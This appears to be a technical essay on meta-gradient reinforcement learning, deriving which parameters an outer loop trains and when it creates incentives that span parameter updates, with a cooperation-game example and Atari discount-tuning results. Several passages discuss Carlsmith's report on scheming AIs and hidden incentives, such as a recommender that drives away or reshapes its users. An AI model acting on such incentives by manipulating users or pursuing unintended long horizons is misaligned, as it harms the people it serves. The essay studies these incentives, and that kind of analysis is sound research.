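# Meta-gradient reinforcement learning and which parameters gain incentives over future training

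## Policies, updates and incentives: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The learning rule has settings, such as how far ahead to count reward and how large an update to make after each batch of experience, which engineers usually fix by hand before training starts. Meta-gradient reinforcement learning uses a second learning process to adjust some of these settings automatically, by calculating how small changes to them would affect the agent's reward after a period of learning.

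The second process takes its measurements after the agent has changed, so it can account for later effects than the ordinary learning rule does. It can favour a choice that lowers reward now and makes up the loss only after further training. Some designers rely on short horizons to keep a system from influencing things it shouldn't, such as the tastes of a recommender's users. It matters to them whether a second process lengthens the horizon, and for which parts of the system.

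### An agent with one parameter

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a game small enough to work through by hand. An agent plays round after round against its own past. In each round it defects or cooperates, and its reward depends on that action and on its action in the round before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
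| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the reward in the current round by half a point and raises it in the next round by a full point. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −1/2, although defecting gives a higher reward in any single round.

The *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. Here it consists of one number, θ, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability p of defecting. In a large system, θ stands for the *policy parameters*, which are all the weights of the network that chooses actions.

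An *episode* is a natural unit of interaction; Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the episode, with later rewards scaled down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) describes the goal as long-sighted when the discount γ is near 1 and short-sighted when it is near 0. In the game, switching from defection to cooperation changes the return by −1/2 + γ, except in an episode's last round. Before that round, cooperation therefore gives the higher return when γ is above 1/2.

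Many agents learn before an episode finishes. They add the rewards from a few steps to a learned estimate of the return still to come, a practice called *bootstrapping*. After one round of the game, a good estimator with access to the last action would assign the position after cooperation a value one point higher than the position after defection. The agent could then use this estimate to credit cooperation immediately.

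A *policy gradient* is the direction in which to move θ so that expected return rises. Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992 estimates it from complete episodes. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the update as

θ ← θ + α Σ_t G_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

where α is the learning rate and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient of the log-probability points towards making that action more likely, and the return sets how hard to push.

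### Why an ordinary step gives no credit beyond the update

Suppose each round of the game is an episode, followed by an update. The return is then the reward of that round. Averaged over the two actions the policy might take, the update moves θ by α·p(1−p)/2, always towards defection. This average update is the same size whether the agent cooperated or defected in the previous round.

Cooperating earns an extra point one round later. That point raises the reward of both actions available in the later round equally, so it doesn't favor either one, and the update formula has no term that credits the earlier cooperation. The same is true of larger systems. A REINFORCE update multiplies the log-probability gradient of each action by rewards from the same episode. An action may also improve later episodes, either by leaving the environment in a better state or by supplying more useful experience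 to learn from, but rewards earned after the update are used only to update later actions.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training, describes a similar dilemma. Each day an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Carlsmith concludes that simple policy-gradient methods learn to defect by taking the 1 point. He is not certain, because an agent that starts in a good position receives more reward than it expected, and this might reinforce whatever policy put it there, at least early on.

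For the one-parameter agent, a good starting position does not change the average update. It adds the same amount to the reward of either action, and the resulting changes to the parameter cancel exactly when weighted by how often the policy takes each action. Single updates are still noisy, and the noise depends on the starting position. The cancellation also requires that the current policy chose the actions.

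Bootstrapping complicates this picture because an agent that updates after every round can add an estimate of future value to its reward, and the update can then credit consequences that come after it. Carlsmith considers a related case, in which a human supervisor rewards an action in advance based on its predicted consequences. His definition of the training horizon excludes such predictions and counts only consequences that have happened by the time of the update. A learned value estimate seems to fall between the two, because it is a prediction shaped by past consequences.

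Episodes and updates don't have to coincide either. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), a language model plays several episodes of the same task. The environment resets each time, but the transcript of earlier episodes stays in the model's context, so what it finds out in one episode can help it in a later one, even though its weights never change at test time. Designers can also shorten the horizon, as *MONA* (2025) does by removing the future value of current actions from the training objective. Such training is called *myopic*.

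### Inner and outer loops

Krueger and colleagues describe meta-learning as two nested loops. The *inner loop* is ordinary training. The *outer loop* treats the results of inner-loop training as data from which to learn which learning algorithm works best, and the number of inner steps per outer step is the *interval*. Xu and colleagues write the inner update as

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η)

Here τ is a stretch of experience and η denotes the *meta-parameters*, the settings of the learning rule that the outer loop tunes. The algorithm then scores the updated policy on fresh experience τ′ using an *outer objective* J′(τ′, θ′, η′), where η′ is a fixed reference setting. The *meta-gradient* is the derivative of that score with respect to η. The score depends on η because η affects the update that produces θ′.

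The outer loop adds a measure of performance taken after the update. In a footnote, Xu and colleagues remark that the discount used in this measure could be longer-sighted than that of the original problem and might span many episodes.

In the cooperation game, the two loops can push the policy in opposite directions. When the inner update covers a batch of several rounds with discount γ, the average push on θ for every round but the last is proportional to p(1−p)(1/2 − γ), so a γ below 1/2 drives the policy towards defection. A fixed policy earns −p/2 per round in the long run, which improves as defection becomes rarer. An outer loop that tunes γ and scores the updated policy on long-run reward will therefore tend to raise γ past 1/2.

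The outer loop can adjust parameters other than the discount. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, define the outer problem over a collection of related tasks. Their outer loop adjusts a meta-variable φ, which supplies the starting point from which the inner loop adapts each task's own parameters. When φ is a set of initial network weights, the outer loop adjusts the same kind of parameters that determine the policy's actions.

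In population-based training, many agents train in parallel. At each outer step, the algorithm replaces the weights and settings of the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, then perturbs the settings but not the weights. Krueger and colleagues point out that this lets the outer loop select weights directly rather than through the learning rule. Knowing that a system has an outer loop is therefore not enough to tell which parameters the loop optimizes.

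### What counts as an incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines incentives by what an optimal policy would do. For example, a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision when that variable changes. This definition suits analysis of a stated objective, but training may never find an optimal policy, and it may optimise something other than that objective.

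Krueger and colleagues therefore separate three claims:

- An incentive is *present* to the extent that a behaviour would improve performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would acquire the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- The learner *pursues* it if it actually behaves that way.

If a recommender is scored on how well it predicts clicks, and some users are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive away the hard ones is present. A myopic algorithm may hide this incentive, and an outer loop that measures accuracy over a longer period may reveal it. Even then, the system may not pursue it, because predicting who will leave is too difficult or because other ways of raising accuracy work better. Not seeing the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is hidden, so Krueger and colleagues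 built tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to check for a revealed incentive. It counts as an agent any system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. One example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on the right 90% of the time. If the cheese is instead usually on the left, and the mouse has repeated trials in which to learn this, it starts going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would not change shape if the pipe grew wider.

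The result of this test depends on whether the system is designed or trained after the change. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Likewise, most trained policies would change only with retraining. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Applying the test to one component of a learning system means changing what the component affects, training again, and checking whether the component turns out differently.

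If a coin flip replaces the memory of the last action in the cooperation game, cooperating no longer helps the next round. Training with γ fixed at 0 still pushes the agent towards defection by the same average amount. The agent's θ does not respond to the effect on the next round, so the incentive to cooperate in the original game was hidden from it.

If an outer loop tunes γ, the result depends on the game. In the original game, γ rises and the policy learns to cooperate, while in the coin-flip game, the policy learns to defect whatever γ is. The policy now responds to the next-round effect, but only through rewards in its own batch. The outer loop uses the reward earned after the update to adjust γ.

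A *cross-update incentive* is training pressure towards a benefit that arrives only after a later parameter update. To isolate one, an experimenter has to change only the effects that cross the update and hold the other components fixed. Kenton and colleagues draw a similar distinction in a standard design that pairs an actor, which picks actions, with a critic, which predicts their reward. If the way actions affect the world changes, the critic's best predictions change too. The actor's best rule for picking actions changes only because the critic has changed.

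One of their unsolved cases is relevant to learning systems that shape their own updates. An agent's action may have no effect on its own reward, while its policy changes what a second agent decides, and that decision affects the first agent's reward. Their assumptions exclude agents that exploit this indirect effect, and they leave open which agents would learn to do so. A policy whose behaviour determines the data for its next update relates to its later self much as the first agent relates to the second.

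### The horizon that training covers

Carlsmith uses "episode" in two senses. The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time over which training actively penalises a model for failing to optimise. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, since no gradient has responded to anything later. It may be much shorter, and whether it matches the intuitive episode depends on the details of the training process.

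An outer loop can create incentives that an agent's own updates do not. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, learning as they go, after which the designers keep the agent that does best in the final game. If losing early games could help an agent win the last one, this selection would favour losing them, even though each agent's own updates treat every game separately. He adds that such selection may be much weaker than the pressure from gradient descent.

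Neither sense of the word limits the goals a trained model may acquire. In another of Carlsmith's examples, training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, and the model acquires the goal of collecting them for all time. It might do so because the broader goal is simpler and earns the same reward. Training never penalised the ten-minute goal, so it created no incentive, in the sense used here, for the longer horizon.

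A training incentive is a selection pressure in which certain values of certain parameters score better and the training process moves the parameters towards them. It does not imply that the model represents the future or wants anything. The policy in the cooperation game is a single number, too simple to represent the next round, yet an outer loop can still favour the values that lead to cooperation.

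For a given architecture, the question about meta-gradient methods is therefore whether training pressure that spans an update changes only the meta-parameters or also the weights of the policy that acts. We can examine this through the inner update, the outer objective and the parameters each one adjusts, without asking what the model believes or intends.

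## Deriving which parameters the outer gradient reaches

One inner update moves the policy parameters a small step:

θ′ = θ + α g(θ, η, D)

Here D is the batch of experience the policy collected with weights θ, and g is the direction in which the learning rule moves those weights. The outer loop gives the updated weights θ′ a score J(θ′), which depends on both θ and η and so has a derivative with respect to each.

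### One update, with the data fixed

For a given batch, the chain rule gives

dJ/dη = α (∂g/∂η)ᵀ ∇J(θ′)

dJ/dθ = (I + α ∂g/∂θ)ᵀ ∇J(θ′)

where ∇J(θ′) is the direction in which a change to the updated weights would raise the score fastest, and I is the identity matrix.

The factor I + α ∂g/∂θ includes the identity because the update starts from θ, so a change to θ is still present in θ′. It includes α ∂g/∂θ because a change to θ also changes the update. When g is a policy gradient, it is a first derivative of return, so ∂g/∂θ is a matrix of second derivatives, called a *Hessian*. The derivative for η has no identity term because η affects the policy only through the update.

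A program can compute dJ/dθ without ever using it. The outer loop puts direct pressure on the policy only if it adds dJ/dθ, or an estimate of it, to θ. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, fit four well-known algorithms into one scheme, and the algorithms differ on exactly this point:

| Algorithm | What the outer loop tunes | Does it tune a policy that acts? |
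|---|---|---|
| MAML, which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly to new tasks | The policy's starting weights | Yes |
| LOLA, in which an agent anticipates how its opponent will learn | The agent's own policy, through the opponent's update | Yes |
| The discount-tuning method of Xu and colleagues | The discount and a bootstrapping setting | No |
| LPG, which learns the update rule itself | A separate network that supplies the update | No |

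Over K inner updates, the derivative of the final weights with respect to the starting weights is the product of the factors I + αH_j, where H_j is the Hessian at update j. The derivative with respect to a meta-parameter η is a sum with one term per update. Each term is the direct effect of η on that update, multiplied by the factors of all later updates. The meta-gradient for a discount therefore also contains the factor I + αH, although the outer loop never adjusts θ.

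If the outer objective contains η, the outer gradient has one more term, the direct derivative ∂J/∂η. An outer loop that tuned the discount and scored policies with that same discount could raise the score by changing the discount, even if the policy did not improve. Xu and colleagues avoid this by scoring policies with a fixed reference setting.

### Paths through the data and the world

These formulas treat the batch as fixed, but the policy chose the actions in it, so different weights would have produced a different batch. So far we have differentiated only along the *path through the weights*, but θ also affects later reward along two other paths. In the *path through the data*, θ affects the experience the policy collects for its own update. In the *path through the world*, θ changes the environment in ways that outlast the update.

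To include them, let s′ be the state in which the batch leaves the environment, and average the score over the batches the policy might collect:

F(θ, η) = E_{D∼p(D;θ)} [ J(θ′, s′) ]

Its derivative has two terms:

∇_θ F = E_D [ (I + α ∂g/∂θ)ᵀ ∇J(θ′, s′) + J(θ′, s′) ∇_θ log p(D; θ) ]

The second is a *score-function term*. It works like REINFORCE, except that the score comes from after the update. It covers both of the additional paths, because D determines both the update and s′. An experimenter can separate the two paths. If the environment resets after every batch, s′ no longer depends on D, so only the path through the data remains. If training discards the batch without updating on it, only the path through the world remains.

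Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients in practice, omits this term. Liu and colleagues explain that it differentiates through θ in the log-probabilities but not through θ's effect on which trajectories were sampled. The recorded actions enter the program as constants, which cuts the paths through the data and the world even without a stop-gradient. A gradient method has to restore these paths with a score-function term unless the designer has a differentiable model of the environment.

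Selection gets them without any derivative, because the measured score includes whatever an agent's parameters did to its data and surroundings.

Meta-parameters are in a different position. During a single update, η comes into play only after the policy has collected its batch, so it has no path through the data or the world. With two or more updates it does, because η changes the weights that collect the next batch. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, write the missing part as a *sampling correction*:

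Σ_j (dθ^j/dη) ∇ log p(D^j; θ^j) R(τ)

Here R(τ) is the return of a later policy and j indexes the earlier batches. Their derivation assumes that each batch depends only on the weights that collected it, which leaves out the effect earlier batches can have on later ones by changing the environment's state. If the environment persists between batches, the same expression covers this effect too. The environment's transition probabilities contain no policy weights, so they add nothing to the gradient of the log-probability, and R(τ) already reflects the state that earlier batches left behind.

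### What common estimators keep

| Method | Path through the weights | Path through the data | Path through the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation on recorded data | Every factor | No | No |
| First-order MAML | Identity parts only | No | No |
| Truncated backpropagation | Factors of the last L updates | No | No |
| DiCE and LVC | Every factor | Effect on the average update | No |
| Backpropagation with sampling correction | Every factor | Yes | If the environment persists |
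| Evolution strategies; population-based training | Yes | Yes | If the environment persists |

*Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Jaeger Mountain and colleagues, 2026) describes the first three rows for MAML. Full backpropagation needs a Hessian calculation for each of the K updates, so its time and memory grow with K. First-order MAML sets every Hessian to zero and applies the gradient at the final weights directly to the starting weights. Truncated backpropagation keeps only the Hessians of the last L updates. The paper's proposed method multiplies out the product and keeps only the terms with few Hessians, which it can calculate partly in parallel.

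If a policy has one parameter and each of five updates shrinks a change in its starting value by a tenth, the full product is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. First-order MAML uses 1, and truncation to the last two updates gives 0.81. The binomial method gives 0.5 if it keeps terms with at most one Hessian and 0.6 if it keeps terms with at most two. All of these are positive, so every method moves the starting value in the same direction. Dropping second derivatives in this case changes the size of the outer gradient but doesn't remove it.

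When η is a discount, the outer gradient reaches it only through ∂g/∂η, which is a second derivative of return, taken once in the weights and once in the discount. If an implementation drops this term, the outer loop cannot tune η.

Where a stop-gradient goes decides which parameters the outer gradient can reach:

- If the program treats g as constant in θ but still lets θ′ start from θ, the factor becomes I. The policy weights still receive ∇J(θ′), as in first-order MAML.
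- If it treats every θ in the update as a constant, the outer gradient reaches η alone. This is the arrangement for tuning a learning rule's settings.
- If it treats θ′ as a constant, the outer gradient reaches neither.

The analysis above covers only derivatives. The policy still influences its data and its environment, and an outer loop that copies whole agents can reward that influence no matter where the stop-gradients are.

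### Four cases in the cooperation game

The game against one's past self shows these terms at work. Let p now be the probability that the agent cooperates, and let the learning rule adjust p directly, without the sigmoid. The rewards are as before: 1 if the previous action was cooperation, minus 1/2 if the current action is, minus 1/2. Ignoring the last round of each batch, the average inner update is

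p′ = p + α(γ − 1/2)

A policy that keeps playing p′ earns (p′ − 1)/2 per round in the long run. The size of the update does not depend on p, so the factor I + α ∂g/∂θ is 1.

An outer loop could judge the new policy on its long-run reward. It could also judge only the first reward after the update, which averages p − p′/2 − 1/2, because the old policy took the previous action. With α = 0.1, the derivatives are:

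| What the outer loop tunes | Judged on long-run reward | Judged on the first reward only |
|---|---|---|
| γ | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| α, with γ = 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| p, with credit for the path through the world | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| p, without that credit | +0.5 | −0.5 |

**(a) Tuning γ.** The meta-gradient is α/2, or 0.05, in every round. With an outer step size of 1, γ rises from 0 to 1/2 in ten rounds and passes it in the eleventh. Suppose p starts at 0.5 and γ cannot exceed 1:

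| Updates completed | γ for the next update | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 31 | 1 | 1 |

The policy first learns to defect, then learns to always cooperate. Every change to p comes from the ordinary inner update rather than an outer gradient, under a discount that the outer loop has raised.

If the outer gradient does not reach the policy weights θ, it puts no direct pressure on the policy, but the policy can still acquire a longer-horizon objective through the learning rule. Someone who checks only whether the outer optimiser's parameter list includes θ would miss this.

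A tuned discount can lengthen the policy's horizon only as far as the inner return accounts for later rewards, because raising γ only gives those rewards more weight. If every round is its own batch and the agent doesn't bootstrap, the inner return has no later terms for γ to multiply. The meta-gradient on γ is then zero, and the policy learns to defect.

**(b) Tuning α, with γ fixed at 0.** Every inner update now lowers both p and the long-run score. The meta-gradient on the learning rate is −1/4, so with an outer step size of 0.1, α falls from 0.1 to 0 in four rounds. By then p has dropped from 0.5 to 0.375. If α can't go below zero, the outer loop can't make the learning rule favour cooperation, so it lowers α until the policy stops changing. Without that constraint, α would turn negative and each update would move the policy towards cooperation, against its own immediate reward.

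**(c) Tuning p directly.** In this case, the cross-update pressure acts on the policy itself. The derivative is +1/2, while the inner update at γ = 0 lowers p by α/2. If the outer step size is β, the net change per round is (β − α)/2. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, p rises by 0.05 per round even though the inner learning rule is myopic.

**(d) Judging only the first reward.** The old policy has already taken the action that γ would need to influence. γ can now change only the next action, where defecting gives a higher immediate reward, so the meta-gradient on γ is −α/2. An outer loop can therefore shorten the horizon. If γ starts at 0.6, this one lowers it to 1/2 in two steps and below 1/2 in the third, and the policy then learns to defect.

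The sign of the gradient for p depends on the estimator. Raising p makes it more likely that the last action before the update was cooperation, which contributes +1. It also makes the new policy cooperate more, which contributes −1/2. An estimator that includes p's effect on the game state through that last action gets +1/2. An estimator that holds the game state fixed gets −1/2 and trains the policy to defect.

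Selection includes the path through the world by default. Compare an agent at p = 0.8 with one at p = 0.2, both with γ = 0. After an inner update, their average first rewards are −0.075 and −0.375, so the more cooperative agent usually survives. This fits what Krueger and colleagues found with two outer loops. When the outer loop used REINFORCE to maximise the rewards since its last step, cooperation appeared only if outer steps were more than one round apart. With population-based training, it appeared even when they were one round apart. They suggest that selection was responding to the correlation between an agent's current policy and the state its earlier actions had left.

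A meta-parameter has a path through the world once there is more than one update. Suppose the outer loop evaluates a single reward after K updates with the same γ. The derivative with respect to γ is α(K − 2)/2, which is negative for one update, zero for two and positive for three or more. An estimator that ignores the path through the world gives −αK/2, which becomes more negative as K rises. With K = 3 and α = 0.1, the true meta-gradient is +0.05, but this estimator gives −0.15.

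### Gradient bias and its correction

The path through the data does not affect those four cases because they use the average update, but real training updates on a sample. In one example, the batch is a single action, p = 0.5, γ = 0, α = 0.1, and the agent cooperated in the previous round. Cooperating now gives a reward of 0 and no update, while defecting gives a reward of 1/2 and lowers p by 0.1. The average update is −0.05 and would be the same at any other p, so a change in p changes the updated p by the same amount, and the correct factor is 1.

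Automatic differentiation gives 0.9 on average, because with the recorded action held fixed, the drop after a defection gets larger as p rises. It leaves out the effect of p on the probability of defection, which falls as p rises. The score-function term adds the missing 0.1. If the agent had defected in the previous round, the uncorrected factor would average 1.3 and the score-function term would subtract 0.3.

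Liu and colleagues analyse this kind of error in general. Their target is the meta-gradient that would result if every inner update used the exact expected policy gradient, as it would with an unlimited batch. Practical estimators differ from this target in two ways.

One departure, the *compositional bias*, arises because the sampled weights θ̂ scatter around the expected ones, and the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average. Liu and colleagues bound it by

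C₀ ((1 + αc₂)^K − 1) σ / (c₂ √n)

where σ measures the noise of the inner gradient, n is the number of trajectories per update, and C₀ and c₂ limit how sharply the outer and inner gradients can change. For small α this is about C₀Kασ/√n, so it grows with the number of updates and halves when the batch quadruples. The abstract gives the bound as proportional to Kα^K, which does not follow from the lemma and looks far too reassuring. With K = 5, α = 0.1 and c₂ = 1, the lemma's expression is 0.61 C₀σ/√n, whereas Kα^K is 0.00005. In the cooperation game this bias is zero, because the long-run score is a straight line in p′.

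The other departure is the error in the Hessian that the one-action batch illustrates. This error appears after one update if the outer loop tunes starting weights, but it cannot appear until the second if the outer loop tunes a discount, because the formula for a single update then contains no Hessian. Liu and colleagues describe many published one-step methods as "coincidentally unbiased" for this reason. The errors multiply over more updates.

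This was tested on small random environments in which the outer loop tuned an added reward. With one inner update, ordinary automatic differentiation tracked the exact meta-gradient about as well as a corrected estimator, LVC. After five updates, automatic differentiation's correlation with the exact value was low, while LVC's was still fairly high. LVC restores a missing term by replacing log π in the inner objective with π divided by a stop-gradient copy of π, which the program treats as constant. The first derivative is unchanged, so the policy's update stays the same, but the second derivative now includes the effect of θ on which actions the policy samples. On Atari games, adding LVC to a three-update version of discount tuning improved rewards substantially.

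Vuorio and colleagues dispute using expected updates as the target, because training makes sampled updates. For sampled updates, the correct meta-gradient combines plain backpropagation through the recorded batch with the sampling correction. Estimators such as DiCE insert the Hessian of the expected return, which is an incorrect extra term for these updates. In the one-action batch, the expected Hessian alone happens to give the right factor because the score is linear. Using it together with the sampling correction would count the 0.1 twice and give 1.1.

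Their experiment used agents choosing among 30 options with noisy rewards. It tuned two learning rates for these agents, one for the first eight updates and one for the remaining 21. They compared four gradient estimators from nine starting points. The brute-force finite-difference estimate and the sampling-corrected gradient converged to the same optimum. Backpropagation without the correction drifted away from it, as did DiCE.

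Liu and colleagues answered an earlier version of this argument in an appendix. They agree that the sampled version is the unbiased one for MAML when the inner updates use sampled gradients, but they defend the expected version because its estimates are less noisy. When a setting is tuned during a single training run, they doubt that anyone can say what the unbiased gradient is, since the algorithm can't restart the run or differentiate through updates it hasn't made yet. The MAML question seems settled in favour of Vuorio and colleagues, but the objection about single runs is still fair because their learning-rate experiment restarted its agents many times.

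The dispute also matters for incentives, because an algorithm that omits the sampling correction gives no gradient credit for steering later training data or leaving the environment in a better state, except for the partial credit that DiCE and LVC restore. Vuorio and colleagues found the correction missing from most meta-gradient algorithms, including discount tuning and prominent methods for learning rewards and update rules. A researcher who adds it to remove bias, or to reward exploration before an update, also adds cross-update incentives.

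### Size, noise and trained networks

A derivative gives the direction of the pressure on a parameter at one point, but how fast the parameter moves also depends on the optimiser. In the cooperation game, the gradient on γ is a tenth of the gradient on p because it includes the factor α. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each gradient by its recent size, so with these γ might move as fast as p.

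Noise can make a term in the derived gradient hard to detect. The sampling correction multiplies a later return by the summed log-probability gradients of every earlier batch, so its variance grows with the size of those batches, whereas ordinary policy gradients become less noisy with more data. Vuorio and colleagues measured a variance several orders of magnitude higher for the full corrected estimator than for uncorrected backpropagation through one update, partly because the uncorrected gradient was about ten times too small. The usual way to reduce this variance is to subtract a learned estimate of the return, but this introduces a new bias if the estimate was trained on the same batches.

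Another experiment applied the estimators to a small neural network that set how strongly an agent's training encouraged random actions. The agent searched a 5×5 grid for a rewarding object, and the good and bad objects swapped places every 6,400 steps. The number of updates the outer loop differentiated through mattered most. The sampling correction seemed to help when that number was small and made learning very slow when it was large. An incentive that exists in the exact gradient could therefore have little effect within a realistic amount of training.

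The theoretical bounds don't answer the question for large systems either. Liu and colleagues assume that gradients change smoothly and have limited variance, and they say these assumptions no longer hold at the scale of Atari games.

In the cooperation game, changing p can only raise or lower cooperation, but a network has many ways to raise its score after an update, most of them unremarkable. If the outer objective is the same short-horizon reward the inner loop uses, and the environment resets, then for small α the gradient on θ is close to the ordinary policy gradient. It mainly improves the policy, with a smaller contribution that favours weights that learn faster. The outer gradient pushes the policy in a new direction only where the two loops' objectives differ, as they do over cooperation when γ is 0. Even there, the derivative describes only small changes to the current weights,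 and a behaviour the network never tries contributes nothing to a gradient estimated from its samples.

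## Atari experiments with learned discounts and bootstrapping

Xu and colleagues tested their discount-tuning method on Atari video games, a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning. Their outer loop adjusted the discount γ and a bootstrapping setting, λ. The return switches to the learned value estimate after one step when λ = 0, and only after including every reward in a sample of play when λ = 1.

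### One round of the algorithm

The weights θ supply both the policy and the value estimate. Each round has four steps:

1. The inner update f changes the weights from θ to θ′ on a training sample τ. It makes actions with better-than-predicted returns more likely, moves the value estimate towards the return and keeps some randomness in the policy.
2. The algorithm updates a running record of how η has affected the weights, called the *trace*: z′ = μz + ∂f/∂η.
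3. It scores θ′ on a validation sample τ′, using fixed reference settings η′ to calculate the return.
4. The outer loop changes η by β (∂J′/∂θ′) z′, where β is its step size and J′ is the score.

Xu and colleagues put a minus sign in the last step. That fits their prediction example, where J′ is an error to reduce. For control, they write J′ as a score to increase, so the sign should be plus.

The exact derivative would multiply the old trace by I + ∂f/∂θ. That matrix is impractical to compute for a large network, so Xu and colleagues replace it with a single number μ between 0 and 1. An effect that η had j updates ago then has weight μ^j. The Atari runs used μ = 0, so the outer loop accounted only for η's immediate effect on the weights. Xu and colleagues call this greedy and suggest that it may often be sufficient.

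The outer loop changes only η, so only the inner loss trains the policy weights. Xu and colleagues also did not select among agents. They decided against population-based training because a population of 24 would have multiplied the computation required.

For one action in each sample, and leaving out the value estimate's own training, the change in γ is proportional to

(∂G/∂γ) (G′ − v′) ∇log π_θ(a | s) · ∇log π_θ′(a′ | s′)

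Here ∂G/∂γ measures how much a higher discount would increase the return credited to the training action, and G′ − v′ is the amount by which the validation return exceeded its prediction. The dot product is positive when making the training action more likely also makes the validation action more likely. So γ rises when a higher γ would have strengthened an update that makes better-than-predicted validation actions more likely.

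The validation return uses the reference discount γ′. In the cooperation game, under the same simplifications as before, the average meta-gradient on γ is α(γ′ − 1/2). This matches the earlier results for an outer loop that optimizes long-run reward (γ′ = 1) and for one that optimizes only the first reward (γ′ = 0). Engineers therefore set how far ahead the outer loop optimizes when they choose γ′.

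In the basic algorithm, the validation sample τ′ comes after the training sample τ. To save data in the Atari runs, Xu and colleagues used each sample in both roles, so the agent also trained on τ′ and validated on τ. At least one sample in each pair therefore came from before the update it was used to validate. On such a sample, the outer objective can measure whether the new weights make good recorded actions more likely, but not whether the update led the agent to better experience or left the game in a better position.

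### Scores on 57 games

Xu and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of 57 games for 200 million frames. They built on IMPALA, an actor-critic system in which many copies of the policy collect experience for a central learner. Scores are scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The agents started test games either from positions in recorded human play or after a random number of "no-op" actions, which do nothing.

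| Settings learned | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

These are medians over the games. The number in each column heading is the agent's fixed discount in the first two rows and the reference discount in the last two.

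The original IMPALA agent used a discount γ of 0.99. Xu and colleagues found that 0.995 worked much better, so the fair baseline is IMPALA with 0.995. Learning both γ and the bootstrapping parameter λ raised the median score from 211.9% to 292.9% on human starts and from 257.1% to 287.6% on no-op starts. Most of the gain came from learning γ. Learning λ alone barely helped on human starts and lowered the score on no-op starts.

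The results for fixed discounts suggest that the outer loop did not improve play simply by lengthening the horizon. A discount γ gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so raising it from 0.995 to 0.999 lengthens the horizon from 200 steps to 1,000. With that change, the median score on human starts fell from 211.9% to 114.9%. A learned γ can differ between games and change during training, and Xu and colleagues note that many algorithms learn faster with a low discount at first.

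In one small example, an outer loop with a long horizon learns to shorten the agent's horizon in some states. The agent predicts total reward along a chain of ten steps, which alternate between a reward of 0.1 and random noise that averages zero. The outer loop uses a reference discount of 1 and can set a separate γ for each state. It learns high values in the states with a steady reward and low values in the noisy ones, where cutting the return short makes prediction more accurate.

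On Atari, the discount controls how much credit actions get for rewards that arrive after later updates. The agent trains on 20-step samples and continues the same game from one sample to the next, so a 200-step horizon covers ten samples. With 80 copies of the agent playing and 32 samples in a batch, the learner makes about 25 updates in that time. But an agent with a fixed discount of 0.995 also credits actions for those rewards, through its value estimate.

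Median scores cannot separate these effects. A learned discount could raise the score by reducing noise in the updates or speeding up early learning, even if no action's consequences carried past an update. Measuring a cross-update incentive would require a comparison in which actions before an update stopped affecting the game after it. Xu and colleagues did not run one, and their goal of a higher-scoring agent did not require it.

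### A reference discount that spans episodes

The Atari experiments used an outer discount of γ′ = 0.995, at which a reward 1,000 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its value. This is a much shorter horizon than the many-episode outer discount described in a footnote to the prediction examples.

To extend the outer objective across games, a designer would have to let the return continue past the end of a game. The value estimate that completes the return would also have to predict rewards in later games. In the 2018 algorithm, the inner loss trains that estimate on the tuned return, so raising γ′ alone would not make the estimate predict those rewards.

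The environment also affects which incentives arise. An Atari game restarts from scratch, so an action in one game could affect rewards in the next mainly by changing when the next game begins. If the return included rewards from later games, an agent stuck in a position that earns nothing might do best to lose quickly. A recommender's users, by contrast, carry their tastes and habits from one session to the next. An outer objective that spans sessions could favour settings whose policies leave users easier to please later. Tuning γ could teach the policy to change users in this way only if the inner return also included rewards from later sessions.

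### Giving the policy its discount as an input

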